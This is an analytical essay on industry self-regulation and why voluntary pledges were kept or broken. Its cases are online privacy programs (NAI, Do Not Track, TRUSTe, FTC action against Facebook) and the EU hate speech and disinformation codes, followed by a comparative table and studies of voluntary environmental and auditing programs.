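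Several industry privacy programs faded in the early 2000s. The Privacy Leadership Initiative, which planned to spend $30 million to $40 million on a publicity campaign, handed over its work in mid-2002. The Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition of more than 60 companies and associations, did little after 2001. Gellman and Dixon conclude that the industry created these programs to avoid regulation and lost interest when the threat of it passed.

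The timing fits, but the dot-com crash happened in the same years, and several advertising networks closed or left the business. The NAI's later history is better evidence. When the FTC took up targeted advertising again in 2007, companies began joining, and in 2008 the NAI rewrote its principles and asked for public comment for the first time.

The NAI does not seem to have answered this history directly, but it did respond to a later article by Gellman about its 2011 compliance report. In *Room for Everyone at the Table*, it said that four staff attorneys reviewed members every year, that it had never called these reviews audits, that it vetted companies before they joined, and that only two had ever withdrawn. The last claim is hard to reconcile with the fall from 12 members to two, unless most of the others closed, merged or let their membership lapse. The NAI also rejected the number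 of opt-outs as a measure of success and pointed instead to the nearly 8.5 million people who visited its website in 2011, although visiting a website does not protect anyone's privacy.

The revived program has lasted, and the NAI's annual report for 2025 lists 74 members and more than 70 completed reviews. The NAI retired its cookie-based opt-out in September 2025.

### Do Not Track

A browser setting could avoid many of the problems with opt-out cookies, but only if websites cooperated. Websites had easily evaded browser settings based on an earlier standard called P3P, which nobody enforced. Under P3P, websites described their privacy policies in code, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer used the code to decide which cookies to block. In 2010 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined more than 33,000 sites that used a short form of this code and found errors on 11,176 of them. Thousands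 of sites had copied the same invalid code, which people recommended as a way to stop the browser from blocking cookies.

Late that year, FTC staff proposed a universal Do Not Track mechanism. Browser makers soon offered a setting that sent every website a signal asking it not to track the user. By October 2011, Congress had several Do Not Track bills and the industry had competing voluntary schemes, as FTC commissioner Rosch (2011) described in *Do Not Track*. At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of the main advertising trade groups, promised that its members would honor a browser signal.

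Privacy advocates and advertisers never agreed on what honoring a Do Not Track request meant. The advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data about the user. Advertisers were willing to stop using the data to target ads but wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research.

Then Microsoft announced its next browser would send the signal unless the user turned it off. The alliance said its members did not have to obey a signal the user had not chosen. This was a reasonable point about consent, but it also protected the industry's revenue, since few people change their browser settings.

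The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, spent years trying to negotiate a definition of Do Not Track, the browser signal that asks websites not to track a user. The Digital Advertising Alliance left those talks in September 2013. None of the Do Not Track bills in Congress had passed, so it risked little by leaving. The consortium closed the working group in January 2019, and Apple removed the setting from its Safari browser soon afterward. Most websites had ignored the signal, and the FTC could not accuse them of deception because they had never promised to honor it.

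### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe, founded as a nonprofit in 1997, sold companies a seal to display on their websites. A company had to post a privacy policy that met TRUSTe's standards, follow it and submit to monitoring. The FTC called seals the industry's main means of enforcement. By 2000, more than 1,200 sites had TRUSTe's seal, but only 8 percent of sites in the FTC's general sample displayed any privacy seal, compared with 45 percent of the busiest sites.

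In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman tested whether TRUSTe's seal reliably indicated that a site was trustworthy. He looked up SiteAdvisor's ratings of more than 500,000 popular websites drawn from an internet provider's records. SiteAdvisor used automated visits to find sites that sent spam or spread unwanted software. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest.

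Edelman attributed this to adverse selection, the problem King and Lenox had looked for in Responsible Care. He argued that untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal. Suppose 2.5 percent of all sites are untrustworthy, and these sites are a little over twice as likely as honest ones to apply. If the certifier approves every applicant, about 5.4 percent of certified sites will be untrustworthy, even though the seal has not made any site worse.

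A strict certifier could prevent this by rejecting bad applicants. But Edelman pointed out that certifiers earned money for each certificate they issued and nothing for a refusal.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This shows that TRUSTe did some screening, but it could still have certified sites that didn't deserve it.

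A better objection to Edelman's comparison is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor tested for other kinds of misconduct. A site could follow its privacy policy and still offer harmful downloads. However, most people who saw a "TRUSTe" seal probably took it as a broader endorsement. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* also found that the difference remained when Edelman compared only complicated commercial sites, so the result was not simply due to TRUSTe's tendency to certify such sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

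A competing seal from BBBOnline, part of the Better Business Bureau system, had stricter requirements, and Edelman found it somewhat more reliable. BBBOnline stopped accepting applications for the seal in 2007. Gellman and Dixon suspect that the requirements deterred companies, though the reasons for the closure are unclear. TRUSTe became a for-profit company the following year.

In November 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of deceiving the public. TRUSTe had said that it recertified every company annually, but between 2006 and January 2013 it skipped the annual check in more than 1,000 cases. It had also let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop making such claims. The FTC could act because annual recertification was a specific promise, but TRUSTe had broken it for about seven years. The case did not address Edelman's main criticism, that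 TRUSTe certified too many of the wrong sites.

### What enforcement against Facebook achieved

The FTC also used its deception authority in cases against Facebook, a much larger company. In November 2011 the agency accused Facebook of breaking a series of promises. For example, Facebook had told users that they could limit information to "Friends Only," but apps that their friends used could still collect it. It had also made public some information that users had marked as private.

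Facebook settled with the FTC without paying a fine, because the agency generally cannot impose one for a first deception. The order, which became final in August 2012, barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before overriding their settings. Facebook also had to set up a privacy program and hire outside assessors to review it every two years for 20 years. Any breach of the order could lead to fines.

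In 2018 the public learned that a personality quiz app had collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users and that the data had gone to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Most of these people had never used the app, which got their data through friends who had. The FTC had identified this problem in 2011. An outside assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had approved Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned of the data transfer in December 2015.

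The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order in several ways. Four months after the order became final, Facebook had stopped warning users on its main privacy settings page that their friends' apps could obtain their information, but had kept sharing it. Facebook had also used phone numbers people gave it for account security to target ads.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, then by far the largest privacy penalty in the world. The new order required an independent privacy committee on the company's board and required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance regularly. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not restrict how much data Facebook could collect. The penalty equaled slightly more than a month of the company's 2018 revenue, and its share price rose when the amount leaked.

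Enforcement therefore had force, but only after eight years and two cases. It also depended on Facebook having made promises specific enough for the FTC to show that it had broken them. The FTC could also hold a company to its claim that it followed an industry code. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, and the FTC's complaint also accused it of falsely claiming to follow the NAI's code.

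A company that never joined the NAI could not face that charge. Next TV's *Advertisers to White House* noted this limit for voluntary privacy codes in general. Since 2004 California has required commercial websites that collect its residents' personal information to post a privacy policy, so most companies must have one. But they can write that they "may" share data with "partners" for "business purposes," which is hard to violate. A company's lawyers have an obvious reason to prefer such wording, but no one has measured how much the FTC's cases encouraged it.

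### State laws and the missing federal one

States eventually wrote the general privacy rules that Congress had not. California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, and 22 states had privacy laws by June 2026, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). These laws typically let people see and delete their data and opt out of its sale, regardless of what the company has promised.

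State privacy laws have also revived the idea behind Do Not Track. A newer browser signal, Global Privacy Control, uses much the same technology to tell a website that the user does not want it to sell or share their data, but companies can now be penalized for ignoring the signal. California requires businesses covered by its law to obey it, and in 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case brought partly over its failure to do so. The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) now offers a browser extension that sends the signal and says it is designed to comply with the laws of more than a dozen states.

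The United States still had no general federal privacy law in late 2026. In 2022 a House committee approved a bill 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it, partly because California's leaders objected that it would override their state's law. The latest Republican proposal, the SECURE Data Act, has run into the same dispute. At a House hearing in June 2026, supporters wanted one national standard in place of many state ones, while opponents said the bill would favor companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), by the privacy software vendor Captain Compliance, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September.

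## Hate speech and disinformation codes in the European Union

The European Union followed through on its threat to legislate, whereas the US Congress never passed the general privacy law that American web companies had promised to make unnecessary. Large online platforms signed a voluntary EU code on illegal hate speech in 2016 and another on disinformation in 2018, while officials openly discussed legislation. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022 and integrated both codes into its framework in 2025.

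Governments gave up no existing law in exchange for the codes. A 2008 EU decision already required member states to criminalize public incitement to racist or xenophobic hatred, and a platform that knowingly left illegal content online could be held liable. But EU law set no deadline for handling complaints, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, chose not to propose one.

### Testing the hate speech code

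Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to the hate speech code in May 2016, and eight more companies joined later. They mainly promised to review most reported posts within 24 hours and remove illegal hate speech. The code set no target for removals. Because the deadline applied only to most reports, a company could take weeks to review nearly half of them and still meet it.

The Commission checked compliance by having outside groups send test notices to platforms. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes the process. For about six weeks, the groups looked for posts they considered illegal and reported them as ordinary users would. If a platform ignored a notice, they could report the post again through a channel for "trusted flaggers," organizations whose expertise the platform recognizes. The groups recorded what the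 platform did and how long it took, and the Commission published the results. Twelve organizations took part in the first round and 36 in the seventh.

The table gives the average for all the platforms tested, by the date the Commission published each round.

| Published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 81% | 70% |
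| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

After the poor first round, the EU's justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, warned the companies to improve within months if they wanted to avoid a law. They improved, but Germany was also legislating. A 2017 German law gave large social networks 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and allowed fines of up to €50 million for failing to handle complaints properly. The biggest jump in speed came between the second and third rounds, as that law took effect, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the code alone.

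The reason for the later decline is unclear. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter does not explain it, because the seventh round ended in May 2022 and Musk took over that October. TikTok sped up that year while the other main platforms slowed down. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) still described every company as "on target," because each had reviewed more than half of its notices within a day. The platforms removed about 70 percent of posts calling for murder or violence against a group.

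### What the tests could not measure

The companies knew roughly when the official tests would take place. One participant told Michalon that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during them. A Commission official conceded that the companies probably knew when they were being tested but doubted that this changed their behavior.

Some of the same groups therefore ran their own tests. Michalon compared one coalition's results from official tests in 2018 and 2019 with those from its separate tests in 2019 and 2020. With few exceptions, platforms removed a larger share of posts within 24 hours during the official tests. The groups campaign against hate speech and may have wanted to show that the platforms were doing badly, but they had the same motive in both kinds of test.

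The Commission held no official test between 2022 and late 2025. *Monitoring Report 2024* (Berecz and Hofacker, 2024) describes an unofficial test in autumn 2024, in which TikTok removed 49.7 percent of the posts that ordinary users reported and YouTube removed only 10.2 percent. YouTube had removed 90.4 percent of reported posts in the official test two years earlier. The two tests used different posts and a different mix of reporting channels, so the fall may be smaller than it looks.

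Results also varied widely between countries, which an EU-wide average does not show. In one unofficial test that Michalon describes, platforms assessed 98 percent of notices from Estonia and Slovakia but 2 percent of those from Romania.

The tests could not detect wrongful removals, because the groups reported only posts they believed were illegal. A platform that deleted every post anyone reported would have scored 100 percent. Testing whether platforms deleted lawful speech too readily would have required reporting lawful posts as well.

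The tests also left out hateful posts that nobody reported. By early 2019, software was flagging about 65 percent of the hate speech that Facebook removed, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019). Tests based on notices therefore covered a small part of Facebook's moderation and could not show whether users were seeing less hate speech.

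The same assessment cites a study of about 175 "haters" who posted 60,000 hateful tweets in 2016 but only 7,400 in a later period. This drop may not show progress. If researchers choose people because they were very active in one year, many will post less later even if the platform does nothing, because they lose interest or move elsewhere.

### Promises on disinformation that nobody could verify

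In April 2018 the Commission called for a code on disinformation and said it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. It defined disinformation as false or misleading information that people spread for profit or to deceive the public and that may cause public harm. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the code that October, along with advertising trade associations. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020.

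The code contained 15 commitments. Signatories would stop advertising money from reaching sites that spread disinformation, label political ads, act against fake accounts, help users find reliable sources, and give researchers access to data. But each signatory decided which commitments applied to it and how to carry them out, and Twitter left out two.

Every company would report on its own progress once a year, and the signatories promised to choose an independent organization to review the reports, but they never did. ERGA (2020), the group of national media regulators that the Commission had asked to help monitor the code, called this a breach.

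The regulators tried to check the reports but found very little information about individual countries, as most figures covered the whole EU or the world. Facebook, for example, reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts worldwide in the first three months of 2019. That figure does not show how many fake accounts Facebook missed, how many of the disabled accounts were spreading disinformation, or whether Europeans saw less disinformation as a result.

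Political ads were a partial exception. The main platforms created public ad archives before the European Parliament elections of May 2019, and Facebook's showed about €31.5 million of political advertising in the EU between March and September. This information was new and useful, but researchers could not tell whether the archives were complete, and ERGA found that platforms had not labeled every political ad. Only Facebook reported any steps to make ads about political issues, as opposed to candidates and parties, more transparent.

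Facebook promised a group of academics a large data set on the links people shared, and supplied it in February 2020 after long delays. In 2021 an Italian researcher noticed that the data did not match figures Facebook had published elsewhere. Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its American users.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) reached much the same conclusions as ERGA. The code had made platforms' policies more transparent, but the companies had chosen their own indicators, so nobody could compare the companies or measure the code's effect. Some of the ads they reported removing were ordinary misleading advertisements. A separate study for the Commission recommended keeping and strengthening the code. Jourová, by then a Commission vice-president, said "the time has come to go beyond self-regulatory measures," EUbusiness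 reported.

### A stricter code and an easy exit

The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, while work continued on a new disinformation code. In June 2022, 34 companies and organizations signed the new code, which had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. The largest platforms agreed to report every six months, with common indicators and figures for each country. This addressed much of the criticism from 2020, but signatories could still choose their commitments, and the companies still produced the data.

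Twitter withdrew from the disinformation code, which had no penalty for leaving, in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, replied on Twitter that the company could not escape its obligations, because fighting disinformation would become a legal requirement that August. Twitter, soon renamed X, remained a signatory of the hate speech code.

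Other companies stayed in the code but reduced their commitments. In January 2025, as the Commission prepared to bring the disinformation code under the Digital Services Act, Google told the Commission that adding fact-checks to search results and YouTube videos was not appropriate or effective for its services, and said it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments. Other large platforms also dropped commitments, including those on political advertising, which a new EU law was about to regulate.

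The timing was probably deliberate. Once the code came under the Act, auditors would check whether a company was keeping the commitments it had accepted, so each commitment carried more legal risk. The FTC's power to act against deceptive practices gives American companies a similar reason to promise less.

### How the Digital Services Act changed the codes

The Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since August 2023 the first of these companies have had to assess how their services might spread illegal content or harm elections and public debate, and take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. They must pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

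The Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed a revised hate speech code under the Act in January 2025. According to *EU's Code of Conduct Countering Online Hate Speech* (King, O'Keeffe and English, 2025), it was the first voluntary code to go through this process. The Commission and the board endorsed the disinformation code in February, and it took effect under the Act on July 1. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a similar arrangement.

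Signing remains voluntary, but the codes are now a benchmark for judging whether a very large platform has done enough to reduce risks. A signatory has good evidence of compliance if auditors find that it has kept its commitments, although the Commission can still find its measures inadequate. A platform that refuses to sign has to show that it manages the same risks in another way, and the Commission may take an unexplained refusal into account.

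Breaking a code does not automatically lead to a fine, because the Commission must first prove a breach of the Act itself. BIPT's *Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* explains that if signatories systematically fail to keep their commitments, the Commission and the board can invite them to take further measures. Smaller signatories have less at stake, since only seven of the 12 services covered by the hate speech code are large enough for the annual audit. The other five include Twitch and Dailymotion.

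The first official test under the revised hate speech code took place in November and December 2025. *Online Hate Moderation* (Szczepanski, 2026) states that platforms removed 60.6 percent of the reported content. This is slightly below the 2022 figure, but the Commission says the method has changed too much for a fair comparison.

There is also some doubt about whether every platform kept its main promise. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) says that the platforms tested reviewed the majority of notices within 24 hours. But INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), from the network of anti-hate groups that coordinated the test, gives these figures for reviews within a day:

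| Platform | Reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 82.2% |
| TikTok | 76.9% |
| Facebook | 72.3% |
| X | 55.0% |
| YouTube | 19.9% |

The groups received no sign that YouTube had assessed 74 percent of their notices. Disputed cases may explain part of the discrepancy. All the platforms except X disputed a significant share of the notices or classed them as errors, and the Commission says many of the errors arose because the groups used the wrong reporting channel. But if experienced organizations struggle to find the right channel, ordinary users probably do too.

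### Penalties under the Act

The Commission opened its first formal case under the Act in December 2023, against X, and in December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, the first fine under the Act. The Commission found that X's blue check mark misled users because anyone could pay for "verified" status, that its archive of ads was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data.

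The Commission fined X for breaching the Act, not for breaking either code. X had left the disinformation code more than two years earlier, and the hate speech code does not cover the issues behind the fine. But platforms had promised ad archives and access for researchers in 2018, and the Act had made both legal duties, so X still had to provide them after leaving the code. When the Commission imposed the fine, it was still investigating how X handled illegal content and the manipulation of information, which are closer to the subjects of the two codes.

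Several other cases cover some of the same subjects as the codes but are not based on them. In December 2024 the Commission began investigating whether TikTok had done enough to protect Romania's presidential election from manipulation. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard for users to report illegal content. Other enforcement has little to do with either code. In 2024, for instance, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw a program that rewarded users for watching videos, after the Commission raised concerns that the program was addictive.

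### Did the codes let governments avoid free-speech protections?

Free-speech groups objected to the hate speech code from the start. The digital rights organizations EDRi and Access Now pulled out of talks with the Commission in May 2016, complaining that the Commission had negotiated the code without them. Bukovská (2019), of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, later examined the code's legal basis and how the Commission and the companies had adopted it.

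Critics argue that the codes let governments obtain removals they could not order by law. A government that orders a platform to delete a post needs a law that forbids the post, and the author can challenge the order in court. Under the 2016 code, platforms first checked reported posts against their own rules, which can forbid lawful speech, and considered national law only where necessary. If officials threaten to legislate unless platforms remove more, a platform may delete a lawful post to please them, and the author has no government order to challenge.

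The Commission replied that the code supported existing criminal law and that the groups testing it reported only content they considered illegal. It also argued that a removal rate of about 71 percent showed that platforms were respecting free expression and not removing lawful posts, according to EUbusiness.

The removal rate does not measure whether platforms made the right decisions. They may have wrongly deleted some of the 71 percent of reported posts they removed and wrongly kept some of the other 29 percent. In 2022 Facebook said that 15.5 percent of the posts reported to it in the test did not break its rules or the law, which suggests that expert groups and platforms often disagree about which posts do.

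Appeals offer some evidence of mistakes. Facebook received 1.1 million appeals over hate speech decisions in the first quarter of 2019 and restored 130,000 posts or other items. Many people whose posts it wrongly removed may never have appealed, and Facebook was reviewing its own decisions. The figures also don't show how many mistakes resulted from European pressure.

The objection applies more strongly to disinformation, because false statements are usually legal, though the disinformation code mainly called for labels, transparency and action against fake accounts. Platforms deleted false claims during the pandemic. YouTube removed more than 15,000 videos about the coronavirus in March and April 2020, and that June the Commission asked signatories for monthly reports on their efforts. YouTube had its own reasons to act and was applying its policies around the world, so it might have removed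 the videos without a European code.

The dispute became diplomatic in December 2025, when the US government barred Breton and four campaigners from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. Two of the campaigners led HateAid, a German group that had helped test the hate speech code in 2022. The Commission condemned the decision, saying that free expression was a fundamental right in Europe and that the EU was entitled to regulate its own market.

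The Digital Services Act addresses part of the original complaint. When platforms remove a post, they must now give the user a reason, even if the post broke only the platform's own rules. Users of all but the smallest platforms can appeal to the company and then to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding.

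## What separates the pledges that were kept from those that were not

Companies can keep a pledge without achieving much. American food companies met their own nutrition standards in every ad in the 2013 sample, yet they advertised much the same kinds of food as before. European carmakers missed their target but still cut emissions substantially. The table shows both whether firms did what they promised and what changed, though each entry simplifies a more complicated record. Under "Did it pay?", it shows whether keeping the promise benefited the firm, leaving aside any penalty or new law.

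| Case | What the state gave up | How specific? | Who checked? | Cost of a breach | Backstop | Firms | Did it pay? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, US chemicals, from 1989 | No existing law | Vague; procedures, not results | Members; outside auditors from 2005 | Embarrassment among peers | Agencies enforcing existing laws | Roughly 130–190 | Yes for accidents, often not for emissions | Probably fewer accidents; no benefit for emissions |
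| INPO, US nuclear plants, from 1979 | Some control of training | Detailed standards | Industry inspectors | Bad grade, costlier insurance | NRC can close reactors | 26 in 2011 | Mostly | Much better performance; INPO's share unknown |
| NASD and Nasdaq dealers, to 1996 | Most routine policing | Detailed rules | NASD | Fines or expulsion, not used here | SEC, slow to act | Dozens of large dealers | No | NASD ignored signs of price-fixing |
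| Derivatives dealers, from 1995 | A possible law | Specific reports | Outside auditors | No legal penalty | Very weak | 6 | Cost little | Kept, but offered little protection |
| SEC program for investment banks, 2004–08 | Standard capital formula | Specific ratios | About 20 SEC staff | Loss of easier capital rules | SEC, with limited power over parent companies | 5 | Partly | Bear Stearns met its ratio and still collapsed |
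| LIBOR, to 2012 | No existing law | Specific | Bankers' trade association | Little before 2012 | None for the rate itself | Panels of large banks | No | Banks manipulated the rate |
| NAD, US advertising claims, from 1971 | No existing law | Specific to each claim | Rivals and NAD lawyers | Publicity, referral to the FTC | FTC | Any national advertiser | Often not | Few open refusals; full compliance unknown |
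| US food ads to children, from 2006 | Possible new rules | Specific, but companies first wrote their own standards | Industry program | Mainly publicity | Weak since 1980 | 10 at first | Partly | Kept; little change by 2013, more by 2022 |
| European carmakers, 1998–2008 | A possible law | Specific, but only for the group | Commission and industry | A law for everyone | A threatened law, years away | ACEA's members | Partly | Missed by about 13 grams |
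| UK salt targets, 2003–10 | A possible law | Specific from 2006 | Public agency | Risk of a law | Ministers' repeated threats | Many | Mostly not | Large fall in intake, but short of the goal |
| UK Responsibility Deal, from 2011 | Pressure on companies | Often vague | Companies' own reports | Very little | Weak | Many | Often work already under way | Fall in salt intake slowed |
| UK sugar in food, 2016–20 | A possible law or tax | 20 percent cut | Public agency | Vague threat of further measures | Weak | Many | No | 3.5 percent cut |
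| UK packaged milk drinks, to 2021 | A tax, for the time being | 20 percent cut | Public agency | Possible loss of tax exemption | A tax ready to extend | Makers of one type of product | Fairly cheap to keep | 29.7 percent cut by 2020 |
| US advertising networks (NAI), from 2000 | A possible privacy law | Specific but narrow | TRUSTe | Members could leave freely | FTC; threat of a law faded in 2001 | 12, then 2 | No | Faded, then revived from 2007 |
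| EU hate speech code, 2016–22 | A possible law | Most notices within 24 hours | Outside groups | Publicity | Commission; German law | 4, later 12 | Partly | 90 percent on time in 2020, 64 percent in 2022 |
| EU disinformation code, 2018–22 | A possible law | Firms chose their commitments | Companies themselves | Very little | Commission's threat of a law | Main platforms and trade groups | Mostly not | Nobody could measure its effect |

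Governments rarely gave up a law they already had. Similarly, according to *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, most voluntary environmental programs cover pollutants that no law yet controls.

Comparing whole industries can mislead because they differ in many ways. The most useful comparisons are between similar firms under different conditions: British salt reduction before and after 2011, packaged milk drinks versus café milkshakes, and American advertising networks as the FTC's interest in privacy faded and returned. In all three cases, companies did more when the government was more likely to act against them.

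### A condition for keeping a pledge

A simple formula shows how several of these features could work together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any industry. A firm keeps its pledge when:

saving from a breach < (chance of detection × penalty) + (rise in the chance of a law caused by its own breach × its loss from that law)

Suppose a firm would save 10 by breaking its pledge and would lose 200 if a law passed. In an industry of five firms, one firm's breach is easy to notice and might raise the chance of a law by 0.1. The expected loss from breaking the pledge is then 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is more than the 10 saved, so the firm keeps its pledge even without a penalty.

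In an industry of 180 firms, the same breach might raise the chance of a law by only 0.002, at an expected cost to the firm of 0.4. If the firm gains 10 from the breach, the expected penalty must be at least 9.6 to remove the incentive. With a 0.2 chance of getting caught, that requires a penalty of 9.6 ÷ 0.2 = 48. Without such a penalty, each firm has a reason to free-ride, even if all 180 fear the law equally.

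Better checking reduces the penalty the industry needs. If the chance of detection rises from 0.2 to 0.8, a penalty of 12 is enough. But the expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty, so it falls to zero if nobody looks for breaches or nobody punishes them.

The second half of the formula depends on how much the firm's own breach changes the chance of a law. If a legislature has ruled out regulation, as Congress largely did for private derivatives in 2000, breaking a promise changes that chance very little. The same is true if a law is certain to pass, although firms may then improve in preparation for it. A threat aimed at a whole industry can also be too diffuse to influence any one company, which was a weakness of the carmakers' pledge.

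If keeping a pledge saves a firm money, the firm should comply without any threat. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, gives the example of fishermen at Port Lincoln, Australia, who limited their own catches. Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, reports there that the fishermen earned more and spent less because they left enough lobsters and tuna to breed.

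The formula assumes that managers know these costs and weigh them correctly. But they may overlook a profitable improvement, or keep a promise because their profession expects it, as Rees argued nuclear managers did. The formula also treats other firms' behavior as fixed. If many competitors are already breaking the pledge, one more breach adds little to the chance of a law, so each firm has even less reason to keep it.

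### What studies of other pledges found

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. These plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to if they had a history of breaking the rules.

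Plants were also more likely to keep the commitment when they made it without an explicit threat of punishment. This suggests that a stronger threat doesn't always produce a better pledge. Close supervision seems to help, but a company that promises to police itself to escape punishment may not mean it. The plants that volunteered without a threat may also have been more conscientious to begin with, so some of the difference could be a selection effect.

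*Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviewed research on voluntary environmental programs in rich and developing countries. Most improvements that researchers could attribute to the programs were small. The programs worked best when a government could verify companies' claims and could plausibly impose mandatory rules instead.

Estimates of the effect of 33/50, an American program to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals, vary widely. According to Coglianese and Nash, one study found that joining reduced a company's toxic releases by about 28 percent over the first three years. Another found that companies had made most of the cuts before the program began. A third found that the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared when two chemicals were excluded because companies already had to phase them out under ozone-protection rules. The Environmental Protection Agency had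 also announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals, so the expected regulation may have caused part of any real reduction.

Weak checking let some companies claim credit they had not earned. Participants in a federal greenhouse gas registry chose which figures to submit, and reported reductions while their total emissions rose. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general found that some members of Performance Track, the agency's program for environmental "leaders," had more violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector.

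Strict entry rules can prevent this, but they deter companies from joining. Performance Track had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Programs with larger rewards usually had stricter requirements, so they attracted fewer members. A demanding voluntary program can therefore work well for its members and still leave most of an industry's pollution unaffected.

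Developing countries have sometimes used voluntary programs because their regulators were too weak to enforce a law. These programs seldom worked. Mexico tried one for its leather tanneries, but it was undermined by the same gaps in public institutions that had made mandatory rules ineffective. Chile did better with negotiated agreements that had clear targets, deadlines, monitoring by trade associations and penalties for noncompliance. It also had a relatively strong environmental regulator, so the design of the agreements may not fully explain the better results.

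### An experiment with honest auditors

Since 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and regulators could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. Yet auditors and plant managers said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was usually less than the cost of taking the required measurements.

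Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and they chose half of the plants in each region at random for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
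- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of plant audits falsely reported pollution within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than an unusually good result. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

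Average pollution also fell at plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

This evidence is unusually strong because plants were randomly assigned to the new rules, which avoids the selection effects common in studies of voluntary programs. But Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They do have some evidence, though not from the randomized comparison, that linking pay to accuracy helped.

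The experiment also took place under mandatory limits that a regulator could enforce. It shows that plants respond to honest reports when a bad report can lead to serious penalties. A voluntary program could copy the common fund and the surprise checks, but plants might respond much less if nobody could punish them.

### When online platforms cooperate

Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie (2021), in *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, compared online platforms with older industries such as film, broadcasting and airline reservations. They conclude that self-regulation works best when firms see a credible threat of regulation and can afford to change. Without the threat, most firms have little reason to act, and if the changes cost too much, they would rather lobby or fight in court. Small groups of similar firms also find it easier to agree on rules.

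The best example of a pledge kept by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube is their removal of terrorist material. They created a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, which lets one platform recognize material that another has already found. By 2021 the database held about 300,000 fingerprints. The companies faced pressure from European governments after several attacks, and almost everyone agreed that terrorist propaganda should come down. Hate speech was harder to deal with because people disagreed about what counted.

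The database is evidence of cooperation, but its size does not show how much terrorist material remained online. Human rights groups also complained that outsiders could not see what was in it. Cusumano and colleagues call their sample small and exploratory, and they chose industries because they resembled online platforms.

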